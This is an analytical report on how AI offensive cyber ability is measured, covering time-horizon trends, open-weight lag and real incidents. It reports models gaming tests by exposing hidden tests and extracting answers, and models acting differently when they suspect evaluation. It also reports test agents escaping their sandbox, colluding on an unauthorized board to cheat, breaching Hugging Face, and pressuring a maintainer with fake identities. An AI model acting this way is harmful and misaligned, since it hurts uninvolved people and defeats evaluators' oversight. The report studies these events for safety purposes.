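METR's evaluation of Sol is the clearest public example of a test that cheating made almost useless. METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) on software tasks, not cyberattacks. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case Sol exposed information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

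| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. The top of the last interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

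Counting cheating as failure gives the most cautious estimate of what Sol can do within the rules. That estimate may be too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks properly if no shortcut had been available. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do and puts the estimate well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several long, especially informative tasks, and it may have biased the result. UK AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise do, excluding those runs removed many of its failures, and the 71-hour result is too high.

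METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which is separate from its cybersecurity threshold. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They are plausible, but the time-horizon test contributed little to them, and an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it.

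METR also notes that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate, like a success rate, therefore applies to a model under particular test conditions.

Newer models may cause fewer problems of this kind. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. METR had already warned that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This warning deserves attention partly because models increasingly suspect when someone is testing them.

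### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of episodes in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model could consider this without concluding that it was in a test, so the figure does not mean that it recognized the test in 96% of episodes.

Other figures are lower, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's attempts at realistic coding tasks, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. At one reasoning setting, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo's scenarios were designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, so they may have looked more like tests than ordinary coding work did.

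These measurements depend mainly on what a model writes, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. Anthropic also looked at Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audits, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about the effect's size or direction.

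Experiments on that question give mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance on safety tests. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. In peralice's tests, by contrast, a sentence mentioning a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task from 34% to 7%. With the same sentence, its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

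Both experiments measured how models behave rather than how well they can attack a target, so it is unclear how far the results apply to cyber scores. A model asked to find a flag has good reason to suspect that it is in a test, but this suspicion affects its capability score only if it changes what the model does, for example if the model holds back or becomes less willing to cheat.

As with deliberate underperformance, a model's suspicion that it is being tested casts more doubt on its failures than on its successes. In tests of safe behavior, the good results are the doubtful ones, because a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

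Models can also be wrong about whether their targets are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to study the July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. So when a model writes that a system is fake, evaluators can't assume it would have behaved differently on a real one.

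### What to disclose with a zero

Readers need to rule out other explanations before concluding from a score of zero that a model cannot do the task. To do so, they need the test report to disclose at least the following.

| Disclosure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts at each task, with time and token limits | The success rate may be too low for the test to detect |
| Model version, active safeguards and number of refusals | The model may have declined to try |
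| Tools, internet access and human help | A real attacker may have more |
| Proof that someone or something has completed the task | The task may be impossible |
| Number of runs with prohibited shortcuts, and how testers scored them | Testers may have discarded or misread evidence of ability |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance, and how often the model suspected a test | The model may have held back |

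OpenAI's account of Sol's multi-day tests on hardened software, for example, omits the number of attempts. For tests on real software, the fourth item is often unavailable, because nobody knows in advance whether a working attack exists. A model's failure on such a test can still be informative if another model or a human researcher later succeeds against the same version under similar conditions.

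METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Government evaluators are still working out common practices. According to UK AISI, an international network for AI measurement and evaluation met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

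## How fast unreliable becomes reliable

An attacker who can't rely on a model today may only have to wait for a better one. The longer that wait, the more protection unreliability gives. Researchers can estimate the wait from time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models complete at a chosen success rate.

### What the gap between two horizons measures

To fit a time horizon, testers first work out how long a human expert would need for each task in a set. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer. A typical curve is

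P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/b). The 50% horizon is therefore R times as long as the 80% horizon, where R = 4^(1/b).

If b is 1, R is 4, and a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time. If b is 4, R is about 1.4, and a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time completes 85-minute tasks 80% of the time. A smaller R means a narrower range of task lengths at which the model is unreliable.

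Real ratios can be fairly large. On software tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 4, according to METR figures cited by a contributor to the discussion of the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of unreliability because a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, which may include some tasks the model always solves and others it never solves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

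### Estimates of the doubling time

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the 50% horizon for cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that the horizon was doubling roughly every eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. UK AISI later said that its November 2025 estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, R stays the same.

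In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate comes from short, self-contained tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Human experts had timed over a third of the tasks, and UK AISI used experts' estimates for the rest. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. If it doubled every 4.7 months, a 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, which accounts for some of the difference. In May, UK AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

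Independent studies also found short doubling times. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) evaluated models from the previous five years on five cyber benchmarks and found that the horizon doubled about every five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder (*AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

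| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Trends Report | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters | Five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by UK AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The two Lyptus figures show how much the estimate depends on the starting date. UK AISI's estimate may also have dropped from 8 months to 4.7 partly because of a later starting date, but if progress was faster in the later period, that would still be a real acceleration.

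The studies agree much less about the horizons themselves. In mid-2025, Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while UK AISI put it at over an hour. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed as a limitation that the first study had given models only one attempt at each task. Different tasks and different estimates of human time could also produce such a gap. None of these studies is a sound basis for predicting when a model will complete a 20-hour attack, but the time it takes to go from unreliable to reliable depends only on the doubling time and R.

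### The wait from 50% to 80%

Suppose a model has just reached a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length. Its 80% horizon is shorter than those tasks by a factor of R, so later models will reach 80% on them once that horizon has grown R-fold. This takes log₂(R) doublings. If each doubling takes D months,

wait = D × log₂(R).

If R is 5, for example, the wait is about 19 months with a doubling time of 8 months, and about 11 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

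| Doubling time | R = 2 | R = 4 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 19 months | 27 months |
| 5.7 months | 6 months | 11 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 4.7 months | 5 months | 9 months | 11 months | 16 months |

The wait can shrink even if newer models are no more consistent relative to their own limits. If R stays at 5, the proportional gap between what a model does reliably and what it does half the time is the same in 2026 as in 2024, but the frontier crosses that gap sooner.

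UK AISI's February estimate covers only the 80% horizon, but the calculation doesn't need one for the 50% horizon. Once models succeed at a task 50% of the time, only the growth of the 80% horizon affects how much longer they take to reach 80%.

The calculation assumes that this horizon keeps growing at a steady rate, that the attack resembles the tasks in the test, and that the tools, token limit and defenses stay the same. Real progress comes in steps, with each new model version. The result also describes the average task of a given length, so a particular attack may become reliable much sooner or later.

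The same curve gives the wait between other success rates. Moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. Moving from 20% to 50% or from 80% to 94% does the same, so all three steps take equally long. At a doubling time of 4.7 months and R = 5, going from 20% to 94% would take about 33 months.

Some recent changes were much faster. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 26% with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to 59% with GPT-6 Astra in September. This was also a roughly fourfold increase in the odds, but it took between four and five months instead of the predicted 11. Either a doubling time of about two months or a doubling time of 4.7 months with an R of about 2 would explain this, and ten or 11 scenarios are too few to tell which is right.

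Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similar jump earlier. Success rates on the hardest of its short tasks were near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late fall. These rates are averages over the best models available at each time. Irregular also used different agent software over the period, so better models were not the only cause of the increase.

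The biggest change was on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route to the objective. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. OpenAI announced the first Astra model less than ten weeks after launching Sol.

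Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 74% to 100%, high enough to call the ability reliable, or nearly so, under the test's conditions. If Sol's true success rate was 10% and the first Astra's was 80%, the formula would predict a gap of 28 months between the two models.

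The most likely reason for such a large error is that the formula describes an average over many tasks. When models overcome obstacles on different tasks at different times, the average rises gradually. On a single task, one difficult step may stop every attempt until a new model can get past it, and the success rate can then jump from zero to nearly 100%.

There are reasons to discount the Zero Energy result. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the simulation. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol had the same head start. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect a long period in which a model succeeds only occasionally.

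### Later versions, more computing and cheaper successes

A developer can improve a model without announcing a new one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and this may further shorten the wait for reliability. But the later version's clearest gain was completing Cooling Tower for the first time, which doesn't show that later versions turn occasional success into frequent success.

More computing per attempt has a clearer effect. With the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of UK AISI's six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. At least on that task, the token limit, rather than the model's ability, had kept it from succeeding reliably.

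Lyptus also found a large effect, with a bigger token budget raising the 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent doubling time. If R is 5 and the curve keeps its shape, a model that succeeds at a task 50% of the time with the smaller budget would succeed about 74% of the time with the larger one. An attacker who can afford the larger budget could therefore avoid most of the wait for a more reliable model.

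This means unreliability lasts less time than it otherwise would, but it does not by itself explain why that time is shrinking. That would require newer models to make better use of extra computing than older ones did, or attackers to spend more. UK AISI does find that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits.

Successes have become cheaper mostly because the models succeed more often. Higher reliability can explain the whole 2.7-fold drop in cost per success from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on Irregular's long scenarios. It can also explain most of the drop from Sol to Astra. At equal token prices, a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol. Astra succeeded 2.2 times as often on the long scenarios and 2.5 times as often on FrontierCyber, so each attempt was perhaps a fifth cheaper.

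Lower prices can make an unreliable model useful even if its success rate does not change. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, cost $0.28. For the price of one Opus 4.5 solution, an attacker could make 44 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt at a harder task also cost $0.28 and had an independent 10% chance of success, 44 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success.

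Such an attacker does not need to wait for an 80% success rate. The wait matters more to an attacker who gets only a few attempts before a defender responds.

### Where the trend may not hold

The evidence for a faster trend is weakest for long tasks. UK AISI's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six, but that result is compatible with a true success rate on similar tasks anywhere from 54% to 100%. It makes it likely, but doesn't establish, that the model can solve 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours.

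When a model solves nearly every task, there are also too few failures to estimate where its success rate starts to fall. UK AISI says that without its token limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate horizons. The limit makes the measurement possible, but the resulting trend describes models under an artificial restriction.

METR's software tasks have a similar ceiling. When fitting METR's data, *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving out models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This avoids relying on poor measurements, but it removes the strongest models, which would show most clearly whether progress had sped up. METR's estimates for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

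The trend also rests on few models. UK AISI recalculated the February estimate leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the choice of models matters little, but the check can't detect problems with the tasks. For example, if experts had overestimated how long the longest tasks take humans, every strong model's horizon would be too long, whichever model was left out.

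None of the horizon estimates measures success against an active defender, and RAND notes that such tests cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill. Progress against active defenders may be slower. Average scores on Irregular's evasion tasks stayed between 51% and 54% from GPT-5.5 to Astra, while success on long scenarios more than doubled. A model that gets better at developing exploits but not at evading detection may still get caught.

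Neither Sol nor Astra solved any challenge in FrontierCyber's Elite tier, and Astra also failed to solve most Medium and Hard challenges. The waiting-time formula needs a known success rate, so it cannot predict when a model will first solve an Elite challenge.

Past failures on long attacks don't reliably predict future failures either. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at individual technical actions but poor at keeping a plan coherent, remembering the state of a network and recovering from dead ends. At the time, long chains of steps were an effective barrier. Irregular advised against treating such limits as stable, and less than a year later Astra completed nine of its ten long scenarios at least once.

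There is therefore good evidence that the transition from unreliable to reliable is getting shorter for self-contained tasks and for networks without defenders, but the available data do not yet show whether the same is true for the best-protected targets.

### How far open-weight models trail

Developers cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once it is public. Anyone can therefore use a new ability without the developer's safeguards as soon as open-weight models catch up with the closed models that had it first.

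| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which uses a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag across all abilities at four months from January to May 2026. Open models thus seem further behind in cyber than they are overall.

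The lag also depends on the kind of task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that the model did best on bounded technical tasks. Long attacks require getting many steps right in a row, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in results.

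GLM-5.3 shows a similar split between finding flaws and exploiting them. In tests by its developer, Z.ai, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures whether models can find known vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench.

Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, did worse at exploitation. NIST, the US standards agency, found that it never reached full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. An open model can therefore catch up at finding flaws without being able to turn them into working attacks.

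Open models lag by fewer months in UK AISI's July estimate, but the gap in ability may have grown slightly. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months is 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at a doubling time of eight months. The July lag of 4 to 7 months is about 0.85 to 1.5 doublings at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Either way, defenders have fewer months to prepare.

Open models trail closed ones by less time than closed models take to become reliable. Suppose the best closed model succeeds at some attack 50% of the time today, and closed models become reliable, at 80%, in 11 months. If open models follow 4 to 7 months behind, they would already succeed 62% to 71% of the time when closed models reach 80%. A developer that applies strict safeguards only once its own model is reliable would therefore act after everyone had access to an unreliable version of the same ability.

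An open model may already be useful for attacking up-to-date software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the updates containing those fixes had reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a zero-day because the fixes showed the model where to look for the flaws, but even users who had installed every available update would have been vulnerable.

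UK AISI warned with its July estimate that open models might not repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5.

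Neither of those models completed UK AISI's hardest range. If open models trail Astra by the same 4 to 7 months, one that can complete Zero Energy would arrive between January and April 2027. Defenders would have had little warning from Sol's record of no completions, so most of their time to prepare would have to come from the lag between Astra and open models.

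## Evidence from real incidents and from studies with people

In July 2026, two cyber tests of AI models turned into unplanned attacks on real organizations and people. The models faced working defenses and people who had not agreed to take part, conditions that laboratory tests cannot reproduce.

Investigators of real incidents also see only the attempts that left traces, whereas laboratory testers can count every attempt. Attacks that fail early rarely become public. When a criminal or a spy uses a model, outsiders also have trouble telling how much of the work the person did.

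### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, an exploitation benchmark, with reduced refusals and no classifiers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected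 to cyber benchmarks.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned activity in its own network, and OpenAI did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day.

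OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. After an alert on June 27, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It made repairs, then resumed cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again a day later. The earlier formula for detection holds only if a defender who notices an attacker shuts it out for good. In practice, the chance of an effective response can be much lower than the chance of an alert.

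The attack was highly autonomous. People set the benchmark tasks, but the agents chose to target Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. They most often joined to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

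This cooperation makes a success rate hard to define. Suppose only one agent in 1,200 would have found a way in by itself. All ten separate attempts in a laboratory test would then fail more than 99% of the time. But these agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery was enough for all of them, and hundreds were using it within hours.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most of them "failed" and "went nowhere". The low success rate per action did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents could make many attempts and keep the results of those that worked.

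The incident does not refute OpenAI's claim that Sol was "unable" to carry out such attacks by itself. The research model carried out most of the activity, and Greenblatt puts Sol's share at roughly 5%. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker by reproducing an exploit that another agent had already used, but access controls stopped it from going much further. OpenAI's first statement cited range results for models such as Sol and concluded that these capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". That conclusion is better supported for the research model, which was about the same size as Sol but trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

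Whether Hugging Face was a hardened target is debatable. OpenAI's report refers to "hardened production environments", and Hugging Face did have monitoring and a security team. The agents exploited flaws for which no patch existed, but they also used login credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. After the attack, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend cover had been weaker.

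SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. Hugging Face seems to roughly fit the phrase "reasonably hardened" in OpenAI's High threshold. Part of OpenAI's own network was less well protected. On July 19, agents took control of a machine there through an already public flaw, so the machine was probably missing a patch.

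Defenders in the incident also faced a problem that cyber ranges do not test. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked many of its requests because the material looked malicious. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

### UK AISI's July incident

UK AISI's incident began on July 25, while the institute was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and no classifiers. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The gap between the models is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

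In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. Another user flagged the code as malicious, and the maintainer refused it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the exercise. In another case, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment. An attack that Sol prepared failed because the model made a mistake in its own setup, which is less reassuring than a person catching it.

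If the maintainer had not refused, malicious code would have gone into software that other people use. UK AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is also very little evidence about how often such attempts would fail, because a single failure is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. An attacker could also approach many maintainers, some busier or more trusting.

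UK AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started three days earlier. According to iTnews, the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. The results could show whether the ten runs were unusual or whether evaluators had been missing such actions.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

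In both July incidents, the models attacked targets that no one had told them to attack. Deliberate misuse usually involves more human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four, the success rate was 13%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 31%.

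Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the move from exploration to attack and the choice of data to steal. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that each campaign required perhaps four to six critical human decisions. The operation was therefore less autonomous than Astra's browser tests.

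The share of work a model does is also a poor measure of how much it depends on people. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, but the operator's work included reviewing Claude's findings and deciding whether to attack. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. An unreliable model can still be useful to someone who can recognize its mistakes, but Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

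Several security experts doubted the account. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, reports that the researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt" and that Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. The Stack quotes a consultant who made the same complaint. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubts that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

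The complaint about missing evidence is the stronger one, because outsiders could not check how much Claude had done. Anthropic also had to correct its summary a day after publication, because it had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second when it meant thousands of requests, often several per second. Tentler's doubt is weaker now that later models have carried out long attacks with much less help. Those attacks make Anthropic's account more plausible but do not verify it.

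### Misuse cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out attacks directly or coordinated them. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Some of these operations were fast. In one, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing access credentials for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly 50 organizations, and Anthropic describes successful intrusions at three of them. If those were the only successes, the success rate was about 6%, but Anthropic may not have listed them all.

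A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. These failures don't give a useful upper bound on the success rate, because each method may have had a different chance of working. The group did succeed against other targets, including a vendor whose AI access keys it stole.

Anthropic says that these cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Selecting cases this way can make a model look far more reliable than it is. If 1,000 campaigns each had a 2% chance of success, about 20 would succeed, and a report on the ten most notable successes would omit about 980 failures. Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is larger, but according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*,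 it includes only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

The selection can also leave out successful attacks. Anthropic cannot see attackers who use another company's model or run an open-weight model themselves, and it may miss the most careful attackers who use its own models.

### RAND's study of human uplift

A randomized trial avoids much of this selection problem because researchers decide who gets AI and count everyone's failures. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports such a trial, which UK AISI commissioned to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, including novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted cyber challenges. Half had access to AI models, including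 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges formed three end-to-end attack chains. The estimated effects of AI on completing them were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
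| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

"No significant uplift" means that chance could plausibly explain the observed difference, not that the true difference is zero. If 40 novices with AI had a completion rate of 38% and 40 without it had a rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points. The result would not be significant, even though AI might have nearly tripled the rate. A trial would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point increase from 20%. The real trial had only about 78 people with AI across all skill tiers.

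Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so they provide little evidence about whether AI raises completion rates. The low completion rates do suggest that the models of 2025 were not enough to get most participants through a difficult attack. AI could still have helped with individual stages, and the trial found that it helped novices most with the early ones.

Refusals probably reduced the measured effect as well. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial is therefore a reasonable measure of what people could do with AI under the safeguards of the time, but a poor measure of what they could do with an unrestricted model.

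The results were also out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. If cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as UK AISI had estimated, they would have more than tripled since the trial began. A month later, RAND reported that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. That follow-up compared AI agents with humans instead of repeating the trial, so it does not measure how much a novice gains from a newer model.

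### Where incidents and laboratory results agree

The differences in human involvement explain much of the apparent conflict between these results.

| Evidence | Human role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chose targets and approved key steps | A handful of successes against roughly 30 targets |
| RAND trial, 2025–26 | Carried out the attacks, half with AI | Almost no completions of the harder chains |
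| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Set the benchmark tasks | Agents compromised production systems |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Set the cyber-range task | The most serious attempts failed |

The timing broadly matches the laboratory results. No model completed UK AISI's corporate-network range until April 2026. The espionage campaign came earlier but had skilled operators. Most of RAND's participants struggled with models from the same period. Several models could complete the range at least some of the time by July, when agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

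The incidents also support the laboratory evidence that models are weaker at evading detection than at other parts of an attack. Defenders noticed the agents in both July cases, but at Hugging Face they noticed too late to prevent data theft. Even a model that is bad at evading detection may therefore have time to reach its objective.

Laboratory tests may underestimate large groups of agents, because they usually measure separate attempts by single agents. They may also give a misleading picture of where attackers will succeed, because testers choose the target in advance, while criminals can look for whichever organization is easiest to attack. In the extortion cases that Anthropic described, most intrusions began with compromised credentials, so the attackers often did not need to break hardened software. The scarcity of public cases involving fully hardened targets is therefore weak evidence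 that models cannot attack them.

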